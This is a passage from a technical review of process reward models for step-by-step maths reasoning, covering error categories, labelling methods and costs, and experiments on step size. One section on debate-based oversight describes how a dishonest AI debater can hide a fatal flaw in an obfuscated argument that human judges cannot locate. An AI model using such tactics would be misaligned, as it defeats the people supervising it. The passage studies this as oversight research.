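| Non-Redundancy | A step contributes nothing | 80.2 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 10.7 |
| Step Consistency | Two steps contradict each other | 85.0 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 8.9 |
| Deception Resistance | A subtly altered statement looks correct | 82.1 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 6.9 |
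| Domain Consistency | A rule doesn't apply to this kind of problem | 81.3 | 66.3 | 75.4 | 5.9 |
| Empirical Soundness | A step contradicts an established fact | 84.8 | 73.1 | 80.3 | 4.5 |
| Confidence Invariance | A false statement sounds certain | 86.1 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 3.5 |
| Multi-Solution Consistency | None (a different but correct solution) | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 | −3.3 |

The four categories with the largest human lead all concern how a step relates to the rest of the solution. In the next four, the error is mostly in the content of a single step. PathFinder-PRM's scores divide the same way, with people ahead by 15.9 to 28.1 points in the first four categories and by 11.1 to 15.0 in the next four. We would expect this split if judging steps separately hides relations between them, but the categories also differ in other ways. For example, a redundant step is usually true, so training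 a model to reward correct steps does little to make it reject redundant ones. PRMBench also has no category for misread questions or accumulated approximations.

GPRM judges each step using more context than an ordinary PRM: the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and all the later steps. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a version without the later steps attributed the error to the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. Including them reduced this to 15.7%, largely because the model no longer penalised exploratory detours that later steps justified. GPRM scores 7.4 points higher than PathFinder-PRM on contradictions but a point lower on circular logic, so having the whole solution evidently isn't enough to detect circular reasoning. However, the two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context.

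More training on the right examples helps with some of these errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 12,000 more pairs raised its score from 55.0 to 63.2 on circular logic and from 57.7 to 61.9 on missing prerequisites. Its score on contradictions stayed at about 67.

General models have a similar weakness. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on samples from PRMBench. The models identified the first error in 71–77% of cases from the four "soundness" categories (facts, contradictions, domain and confidence), but in only 48–59% of cases from the group that includes missing prerequisites and deceptive statements. Telling the models the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, possibly because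 an answer can show that something is missing without identifying it.

### Missing steps in medicine

The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 14 types of error in clinical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. To create a prerequisite error, they deleted a step that later reasoning needed. They trained a PRM on 6,870 questions of the same kind. It caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 53.4% of those with prerequisite errors and 68.8% of those where a safety check was missing.

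An altered number can be labeled where it appears, but the label for a deleted step has to go on a step that remains, which may itself be true. Training on examples with prerequisite errors raised the share caught by 7.4 points compared with training on the same number of other examples, but it also raised the share of sound solutions with a false alarm by 1.3 points.

### Separating two kinds of mistake

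PathFinder-PRM checks each step for mathematical errors, such as bad arithmetic or a misapplied formula, and for consistency errors, meaning conflicts with the question, an earlier step or a stated constraint. It does both checks in one pass, then uses the results as input to a second pass that estimates the step's overall correctness. In the wage problem, the algebra slip is a mathematical error and the misreading is a consistency error.

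Pala and colleagues also trained versions without parts of this design. Merging the two error types into one lowered the PRMBench score only from 67.7 to 67.3. Removing the separate error-detection pass lowered it to 64.9. So most of the benefit seems to come from looking for errors before assigning a reward, and little from distinguishing the two types. The version with merged types was slightly better at spotting contradictions (70.0 against 68.7) but worse on circular logic and missing prerequisites.

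### Labelling everything up to a point

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that the correctness of a single step becomes ill-defined once an earlier step is wrong, because later steps inherit the error. They therefore label prefixes. A prefix is all the reasoning from the start of the solution to the end of a given step. Its label yₜ is 0 if the first t steps contain no error and 1 if they contain at least one. Adding more steps can't remove an error, so

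yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

In a wrong solution, the labels switch from 0 to 1 once, at the first error. With one step per move, the misread wage solution gets 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the one with the algebra slip gets 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Finding the first faulty prefix is the same as finding the first error, so a model trained this way is trained on the task ProcessBench tests.

Prefix labels also allow training from final answers alone. Jia and colleagues treat a wrong answer as evidence that at least one prefix contains an error, and the model learns which during training. They first scored the whole solution by the highest error probability among its prefixes, but the model soon gave meaningful predictions only for the last prefix, which effectively made it an outcome reward model. They avoided this by using a weighted average of all the probabilities, with more weight on the prefixes with higher error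 probabilities. The method still treats a correct answer as a sign that every prefix is sound, which is often false on hard problems, as the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench showed.

A prefix label doesn't show which later steps depend on the error. If a solution makes a mistake in step 2 and then begins an unrelated calculation in step 3, every later prefix counts as wrong, even if that calculation is correct.

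### Linking each step to its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, record those dependencies. They define the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. A language model first names the premises of each step, which turns the solution into a graph. The checking then has three parts:

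1. The model looks for mathematical errors in the step alone.
2. It checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the other steps.
3. A program goes through the graph and marks any step that passed both checks but has a faulty premise. This is an "accumulation error".

In the solution that misreads the wage, the earnings line is itself wrong, and every later step that relies on it is an accumulation error. A later calculation that doesn't rely on that line would still count as correct.

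The team tested this on solutions to problems from four sets of mathematics questions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and the authors disagreed with 5 of the 71 error annotations they inspected. These are the results on naturally wrong GSM8K solutions, as the share of steps that each model classified correctly:

| Model and context | Correct steps | Steps wrong in themselves | Accumulation errors |
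|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Much of the large gain on accumulation errors comes from the design, because the program derives these errors from the graph while the baseline model has to identify them unaided. The gains on steps that are wrong in themselves, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, are better evidence that a narrower context helps. Mukherjee and colleagues think irrelevant text distracts the models, which tend to accept steps when uncertain. False alarms also increase, especially with small models. On wholly correct GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4%.

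This is compatible with GPRM's better results when it had more text to read. A premise can be twenty steps back, and both methods let the checker see relevant steps that far away, but they differ in whether it also sees the irrelevant ones.

Premise links could in principle also expose omissions and circular arguments. Premises must come from earlier steps, so an argument that is circular or skips a case would contain a step that the earlier steps are not enough to verify. The team didn't test this, but they did find that planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. Given all the earlier steps, GPT-4o classified 75.3% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but 53.8% in naturally wrong ones. PRMBench's errors are planted too, so its scores probably overstate how well checkers catch natural errors.

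### When nobody can find the faulty step

All these methods assume that someone, given the right context, could point to the mistake. Debate experiments showed how this assumption can fail. Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two debaters argue about an answer before a human judge. In the recursive form, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they continue until a claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge reads very little of the argument and relies on the opponent to choose the right part.

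In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, had no fix for it, and thought it might limit other methods that break problems into parts.

Such an argument is hard to answer because the risk of error grows with length, just as the risk of a false alarm does. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

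1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

If each of an argument's 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the argument has a 63% chance of containing an error. An opponent who challenges a step at random will nearly always pick a sound one and lose. The opponent can object that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but could say the same of any honest argument of that length. Changing the step size doesn't change the 63%. Merging the steps into 100 blocks of ten gives each block about a 1% chance of error, and splitting them into smaller steps lowers the chance of error in each.

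*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where both debaters know that the argument is wrong. It uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains no factors. The opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but can't tell which. Smaller steps would eventually make every claim trivial to check ("this number doesn't divide it"), but a number of 2,048 binary digits would require about 10³⁰⁸ such claims.

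### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that the opponent find the error. In their protocol, a prover splits the claim into q subclaims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues inside that subclaim for a fixed number of rounds, d, until human judgement settles the last subclaim. In each round, if the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the size of that error.

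Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only about 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Hiding the flaw no longer helps the prover, because the prover has to know where the estimator is wrong to gain an advantage.

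This creates a difficulty for honest provers, since an estimator could undermine a good argument by casting slight doubt on many subclaims. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, the main conclusion changes with probability at most

ρ × ε

Suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. Refuting that claim requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. In a chain of ten deductions that must all hold, the doubts can fall on different steps at different times and add up, so ρ = 10.

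The main theorem has two halves. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the decomposition is stable, an honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. This only has to hold for nearly all questions. The other half covers dishonest provers and doesn't need stability. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

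(share of questions answered correctly) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation. Training a prover to maximise its payoff should therefore push it towards correct answers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, and joined as authors of the July 2026 revision.

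The estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only if the number of subclaims, q, is small, because the proven bound grows as 8^q, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee also concerns average payoffs, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in any particular debate, and it doesn't identify the faulty step.

The stability assumption is most restrictive for the reasoning that step-by-step checkers usually judge. If each claim is split into ten subclaims in each of three rounds, there are 1,000 smallest claims, and an opponent who can only guess would find a single flaw about once in 1,000 ordinary debates. The new protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful training signal, or 64 for three rounds if ρ is 4. But if every subclaim has to hold, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 10 and the protocol also needs about 1,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues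 suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use probabilities only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

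## What does it cost to label steps of different sizes?

Dividing the correct wage solution into one step per move raises the number of steps from three to seven. A person labelling the steps reads the same text either way but gives seven verdicts instead of three. A program that samples eight completions from the end of each step has to generate 56 completions instead of 24. The extra work created by smaller steps therefore depends mainly on whether a person or a program produces the labels.

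### Paying people to read

Labelling takes the least work when an annotator only has to give one step number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators identified the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. That answer determined the label of every step, so judgements on 1,560 solutions produced 9,856 labels. Smaller steps would have produced more labels from the same number of judgements, but annotators would have had to locate the mistake more precisely.

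*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a much larger dataset built at OpenAI. The team fine-tuned the model that generated the solutions to put each step on its own line, and a line often held a single short statement, such as "So the denominator is 3x-7". Labellers rated each line positive, negative or neutral. They produced about 1.09 million labels, and about 800,000 remained after the team removed quality-control questions and unfinished work. Those cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

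At first, labellers chose between several next steps, and wrote their own if all of them were bad. They spent a lot of time on solutions that often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. After about 5% of the data, the team switched to showing whole solutions and ending the task at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues argue that this keeps the amount of work close to that of judging the solution as a whole. Without an answer to check against, a person can only decide that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it, and by then has read every step before the mistake.

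The stopping rule also limits the extra work that smaller steps create. On the solution with the misread wage, a labeller would stop after two verdicts in either division. On the solution with the algebra slip, the labeller would give three verdicts in the coarse division and five in the fine one.

The team saved more by choosing which solutions to label. It mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that its current PRM rated highly, which had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the labellers, the team estimated that each label chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

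PRM800K is now mainly of historical interest, because current models make mistakes that take far longer to find. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Most of its 52 annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, each solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. The total was 510 hours, or about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 step labels.

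Annotators presumably spend most of that time understanding the proof, so labeling it would take much less than twice as long if each step were split in two. But Hard2Verify annotators can't stop at the first error. Any step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so they have to work out which later steps depend on it. Pandit and colleagues also removed solutions made up of a few long, dense steps, so we can't tell from their times how long very coarse steps would take to label.

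Reliable labels take several people and a lot of time. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Pandit and colleagues added three rounds of review after the first annotation to resolve disagreements. Even so, they acknowledge in their instructions that when a solution misses a case, there is no concrete step to mark. Deleted steps caused the same difficulty in the medical data.

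They couldn't use a model instead because even GPT-5, the best of the 29 checkers they tested, passed only 78.6% of the sound solutions and located the first error in only 62.7% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on this benchmark. The weaker checkers failed mostly by accepting nearly every step. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

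### Sampling completions

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced annotators with rollouts from the end of each step. With S solutions, m steps in each and M rollouts per step, it needs

completions = S × m × M

*Math-Shepherd* used eight completions per step, so labeling a 40-step solution the same way takes 320 completions. Each completion covers only the rest of the solution, which is about half of it on average, so the total is about as much text as 156 complete solutions. Cutting every step in two doubles the number of completions to 640.

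*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) attributes the inefficiency of such pipelines mainly to their fixed design. For example, a fixed number of rollouts wastes effort if a single success is enough to call a step good, because sampling could stop at the first success. When half of all rollouts succeed, that takes two rollouts on average instead of eight.

A bigger saving comes from not testing every step. OmegaPRM, the method that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, developed at Google, looks for the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the search assumes that the first half is sound and moves to the second half. If none does, it moves to the first half. Each round halves the stretch that could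 contain the first error, so the cost per solution is

completions = M × log₂ m (with the logarithm rounded up)

For 40 steps, that means six rounds and 48 completions. For 80 steps, it means seven rounds and 56.

In the seven-line solution with the algebra slip, the search might test after line 4, where rollouts should succeed, then after line 6 and line 5, where they should fail. This locates the error in line 5 with 24 completions, while testing every line would take 56. The saving is small because the solution is short. *SCOPE* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to OmegaPRM in general, since the solutions in these datasets typically have fewer than ten steps.

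Binary search also doesn't require choosing step boundaries beforehand. Luo and colleagues treat any run of tokens as a possible step, and stop searching when the remaining piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. Halving the piece size would take one more round of eight completions.

Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million training examples, 75 times as many as testing every step produced with the same computing budget. The search itself can explain only a small part of this gain, since finding one piece in 16 takes four rounds instead of 16 tests. Much of the rest presumably comes from keeping the rollouts in a tree and also searching those that went wrong. Many of the resulting examples share a question and an opening, so they don't contain 75 times as much information. The researchers trained on a tenth of them. When the resulting PRM weighted a vote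 among 64 solutions, Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of a set of MATH problems, compared with 67.6% using a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with an unweighted vote.

### When the search goes wrong

Binary search assumes that if a prefix can't lead to the right answer, no longer prefix of the same solution can either. If "can't" means a probability of exactly zero, this almost always holds, because a policy that could succeed from a later point in its own solution could also succeed from an earlier one by writing the same steps again. But the search relies on eight failed rollouts, which can happen even when the probability is above zero.

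Suppose a sound solution to a hard problem depends on an insight in step 25, and rollouts from step 20 succeed only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts will fail 66% of the time. When they do, the search wrongly places an error in the first 20 steps and never tests the later ones. Testing every step would at least expose the contradiction, because rollouts would start succeeding again after step 25. Luo and colleagues reduce this noise by removing questions that are too hard or too easy for the policy.

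The opposite mistake happens when the policy repairs an error. If one of eight rollouts from the misread wage equation rereads the question and reaches the correct answer, 6, the search marks the misreading as correct and looks for the error in later steps. This is more likely with models that often check and revise their own work.

With the rule that one success is enough, the chance of calling a step good is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ, where p is the chance that a rollout succeeds:

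| Chance that a rollout succeeds | Step called good with 4 rollouts | Step called good with 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |

Using more rollouts labels more sound steps on hard problems as correct, but it also labels more wrong steps as correct when the policy can repair them. In *Math-Shepherd*, labels from four rollouts matched human judgement on 86% of 160 steps, and false positives increased with more rollouts.

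### Reaching the answer and being right

Even with unlimited rollouts, the label would only show that the policy can still reach the answer from this point, not that the step is valid. Suppose a solution to the wage problem includes the false statement that the man would have earned 1,100 dollars by working all 20 days (he would have earned 1,200), but never uses the figure. Rollouts will still reach the answer, 6, so the step will get a good label. A valid step can also get a bad label if the policy can't solve the rest of the problem.

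Rollouts can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as many of the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench did. The annotators in the 2022 work on word problems used both standards, marking a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing that step.

A label can record the success rate instead of a yes or no. This preserves more detail but gives low scores to valid steps in hard problems. Luo and colleagues found that PRMs trained on success rates classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for those trained on yes-or-no labels. Xu and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with an F1 on ProcessBench of 52.8 for success rates and 54.4 for yes-or-no labels.

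### Reusing the solutions themselves

Rollouts are wasteful partly because most methods discard them after counting the right answers. SCOPE avoids this by sampling only complete solutions, 64 per problem, and comparing them. A second model translates each step into Python. A program then standardises the code, for example by renaming variables and treating 5 × 3 and 3 × 5 as the same, and merges solutions until their steps differ. A step's score is the share of solutions passing through it that reach the right answer. Sullivan and Koller found the same averaging inside GRPO, but there the solutions must match token for token.

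SCOPE needs two model calls per solution, one to write it and one to translate it, regardless of the number of steps. On a sample of 100 problems, *Math-Shepherd*'s method took 19.8 times as many GPU hours as SCOPE, and OmegaPRM took 9.8 times as many. OmegaPRM's binary search therefore took roughly half the GPU hours that *Math-Shepherd* needed to test every step, a much smaller saving than the sevenfold one that the formulas give for 40 steps.

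Each label is based on less evidence, however. Merging reduced the number of distinct steps to 65.5% of the original, so each remaining step represents about 1.5 original steps on average. If a step appears in only one solution, its score is just that solution's outcome reward. When Xu and colleagues merged more aggressively, treating all steps without a calculation (about 27% of steps) as identical, the resulting PRM's F1 on ProcessBench fell from 54.4 to 44.6. For comparison, a PRM of similar size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5.

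SCOPE is also limited to reasoning that translates into simple code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that abstract algebra and advanced calculus may not translate this way, and they kept only problems that the policy solved more than 75% of the time. That excludes most of the cases where labels are hard to get.

### Asking a model for verdicts

A model can also judge the steps directly, without the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, for a total of 64,000 solutions. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. This takes about a million checks, regardless of how many steps the solutions contain.

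To test the labels, the team annotated 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the model's labels. The majority labels matched theirs on 89% of steps, and labels from a single check matched on 76%. If the remaining mistakes were independent, about 30% of solutions of average length would have every label right. The mistakes probably cluster, so the true share should be higher.

The 16-fold increase in checking raised the resulting PRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 63.9 to 67.5. A single check that included the correct answer gave an F1 of 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer led the model to accept flawed steps in solutions that reached it and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. Yeadon and colleagues saw a similar effect when they supplied wrong answers to physics problems.

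Each check covers the whole solution, but the model writes an explanation and a verdict for every step. If V is the number of checks, L the length of the solution and e the average length of an explanation, the text to process per solution is about

V × (L + m × e)

Smaller steps leave V and L unchanged and increase only the amount of explanation. That amount may grow more slowly than the number of steps, since one algebraic move needs less explanation than five.

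Dividing a solution into more steps also makes it harder to find an explanation that matches all the labels. The training examples need such an explanation, so Rahman and colleagues looked for one check among the 16 that agreed with the majority on every step. If each check agrees on any given step 95% of the time, independently, it agrees on all ten steps of a short solution 60% of the time, so at least one of the 16 almost certainly will. For a solution with 100 steps, the chance that any of the 16 does is only 9%. About 63,000 of the 64,000 examples remained after filtering, so this was hardly a problem at around ten steps per solution. It would become one if every move in a long solution were a separate step, unless the PRM needed only the verdicts.

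Voting may also work less well on harder material. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B vote over up to 16 quick checks on Hard2Verify, and found almost no improvement over a single check. Letting the model reason for longer in one check raised its F1 on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Voting removes mistakes that vary between checks, but not those that every check makes. Weak checkers accept nearly everything in olympiad proofs.

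The reliability of the verdicts also depends on what the model has to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering a question. Its human annotators agreed with the labelling model on 84% of steps. A comparison with a frontier model's labels gave a kappa of 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The low figure comes from a small part of the sample, and the criterion was whether the step added "new useful information", which is much vaguer than whether an equation holds. But dividing a solution into many such steps will produce many doubtful labels, even if each one costs little.

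### How the costs grow

Some methods reduce these costs. Placing step boundaries only where the policy has low confidence leaves fewer steps to label, and Lean checks each tactic automatically when it runs the proof. For ordinary written reasoning, the table compares the cost of labelling one wrong 40-step solution before and after splitting every step in two. It assumes that the first error is about halfway through.

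| Source of labels | What costs money | 40 steps | 80 steps | What a good label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, up to the first error | Expert reading time, plus each verdict | Half the solution read, about 20 verdicts | The same reading, about 40 verdicts | A person found no mistake in the step |
| People, every step | Expert reading time, plus each verdict | Whole solution read, 40 verdicts | The same reading, 80 verdicts | A person found no mistake in the step or in what it relies on |
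| Rollouts from every step | 8 completions per step | 320 completions | 640 completions | The policy can still reach the answer |
| Binary search | 8 completions per round | 48 completions | 56 completions | The policy can still reach the answer |
| Merged solutions (SCOPE) | Writing and translating each solution | 2 model calls | 2 model calls, with more code to separate | Solutions that share the step reach the answer |
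| Votes by a model (ScalePRM) | 16 checks of the whole solution | 16 checks, 40 explanations in each | 16 checks, 80 shorter explanations in each | Most checks found no mistake in the step |

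## Has any experiment varied step size and found a best one?

If smaller steps take more work to label and check, the best size may lie between one algebraic move and a whole solution. About a dozen experiments since 2025 have varied step size, and an intermediate size often did best. However, most measured how often a system reached the right final answer, not how many errors a checker caught. Several also changed the amount of training data or computation along with the step size.

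### Training a PRM on merged steps

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, observed that models often write several steps in a row without adding new information. Their method, CFPRM, merges each run of C neighbouring steps into one and gives the merged step the label of its last step. It then repeats this with C reduced by one each time, until C is 1 and the steps are the original ones. The process reward model trains on all of these examples, starting with the coarsest. After training it scores single steps, so the experiment varies the step size in training but not in checking.

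The label rule can hide an error. In the paper's example, a solution has seven steps, of which the fourth and seventh are wrong. The label on the block containing step 4 depends on where that block happens to end:

| C | Block containing step 4 | Last step in the block | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Steps 1–4 | 4 | Wrong |
| 3 | Steps 4–6 | 6 | Correct |
| 2 | Steps 3–4 | 4 | Wrong |
| 1 | Step 4 | 4 | Wrong |

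This can only happen if a step after the error can count as correct. If the labels mark every step after the first error as wrong, the block containing that error always ends on a wrong step. Hu and colleagues base the rule on the idea that a label shows whether the solution can still reach the right answer, as in *Math-Shepherd*. By that standard, a later correction cancels the error, but the PRM also learns to accept some blocks that contain a false statement.

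They tested the PRM with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the PRM picks one. The score is the share of problems where the chosen solution has the right answer. The training labels came from PRM800K, and the tests covered two 7-billion-parameter models, three loss functions (the formulas that training minimises) and two sets of problems. With C = 2, accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Among values from 2 to 4, the best depended on the loss function, though 2 or 3 generally worked best. For a loss that ranks steps against each other, C = 4 gave no gain on altered school word problems and did worse than ordinary training on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

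The amount of training data changed too. Merging pairs of steps adds 50% more examples, and a schedule that starts at C = 4 adds about 108% (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 1.08), which slightly more than doubles the data. Hu and colleagues didn't compare CFPRM with a PRM that had the same amount of extra training on single steps.

In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on both single steps and merged pairs of steps. Each pair takes the label of its second step, so a wrong step followed by a correct one counts as correct. They label pairs this way so that the model will give credit for self-correction. They stop at pairs because longer blocks would have too many combinations of labels for a simple rule. After training, their model scores single steps, as CFPRM does.

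In the main test, a policy writes N candidates for each next step and the reward model picks one. As N rose from 2 to 24, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.7% with an ordinary PRM but rose from 72.2% to 80.0% with the hierarchical one. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of 1/90, so the test set probably had only 90 problems. The gap was smaller on MATH500 with N at 512 (73.6% against 68.8%) and under a point on GSM8K. Merging also added roughly 30% to the training examples in one set-up.

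*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because correct steps dominate their training data. Adding blocks that contain an error but are labeled "correct" could strengthen that tendency. Neither team measured this effect, since both tested only final-answer accuracy.

### Checking less often during a search

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies g, the number of steps a model writes between calls to the checker. Each step ends at a blank line. The algorithm keeps the few most promising partial solutions and extends each by g − 1 steps without checking. It then writes several alternatives for the next step and uses a PRM to choose among them. With g = 1, this is beam search, which checks after every step. The algorithm becomes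 best-of-N selection if g covers the whole solution. The team tested g from 1 to 4.

| Model writing the solutions | PRM | Best g on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7 billion parameters | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, with no special training in mathematics | 1.5 billion parameters | 1 |

Models that were better at mathematics needed less frequent checking. The team then used the strongest model and chose g for each difficulty level using a separate set of problems. This version solved 90.1–90.4% of MATH500 with 41–49% less computation than beam search, which solved 87.0–89.3%.

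Cost alone can produce a pattern like this. Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a random typist and a perfect checker, and a similar calculation works for reasoning. Suppose each step is right with probability p, a perfect checker examines g steps at a time, and the model rewrites the whole block if any step is wrong. If a check costs as much as writing one step, the expected cost of each accepted step is

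(1/p)ᵍ × (1 + 1/g)

| Chance that a step is right | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.11 | 1.66 | 1.56 | **1.53** |
| 80% | 2.50 | **2.34** | 2.60 | 3.05 |
| 50% | **4.00** | 6.00 | 10.67 | 20.00 |

The checker in this calculation catches every error at every block size, yet the size that needs the least computation ranges from one step to four. In the real algorithm, with four alternatives at each branching point, increasing g from 1 to 3 halves the text written for each solution kept and cuts the number of checks by two thirds. The same amount of computation then allows a wider search, which can raise accuracy even if the checker gets no better at finding errors.

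Difficulty has a less consistent effect. On MATH500, harder problems needed more frequent checking. On the still harder AIME problems, all three pairs of models tended to do better with less frequent checking once the budget was large enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME may reward a broader search, or that the PRM's scores are less useful there.

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, derive a best checking frequency mathematically. Their proof adds little because it assumes that finer checking is always more accurate, which is the point in question. They also report that step-level checking wins at large budgets on both easy and hard problems, but their table shows whole-solution checking ahead on the easy ones, 89.7% to 87.4%.

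### Sharing one reward across a stretch of text

In reinforcement learning, step size can also mean how much text shares one reward. *Segment Policy Optimization* uses rollouts to estimate the chance of success at each segment boundary, and credits each segment with the change in that chance. The team trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with segments containing 2, 5 or 100 low-confidence tokens. Accuracy was highest with segments of 2, slightly lower with 5 and much lower with 100, so it did not peak at an intermediate size. The team preferred 5 because it needs fewer rollouts for almost the same accuracy.

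The full method reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for GRPO, which gives the whole solution one reward. But the full method also restricts the training update to low-confidence tokens. Adding only that restriction to GRPO, without any segments, raised its accuracy to 53.6%. In a larger run, the team switched from segments of 10 to segments of 5 partway through. Accuracy kept rising, but it might have risen with segments of 10 as well.

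Two experiments from 2026 found that a middle size worked best. *GRPO-VPS* divides reasoning at informative decision points, and segments averaging four such points gave the best accuracy for a given training time. Segments with two allowed more precise adjustments but made training too slow. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* shortens reasoning by penalising fixed-length blocks that contribute little. Of the sizes tested between 150 and 650 tokens, 350 worked best on three test sets and 450 on a fourth. On MATH500, accuracy was 86.5% with blocks of 350 and 83.6% with blocks of 150. On AIME 2024, it fell from 34.0% at 350 to 29.0% at 650, but that set has only 30 problems, so the drop is one or two problems.

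Other choices can matter more than step size. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on AIME problems while a stronger model judged each step. Evaluation windows of one and three steps worked about equally well, and a window of five slowed early learning slightly. The labelling rule had a much larger effect. The model learned when every step after the first error scored zero, but stayed near its starting level when the judge scored each step independently. The window had little effect partly because a correct final answer had a weight of 3 and the step scores only 0.5.

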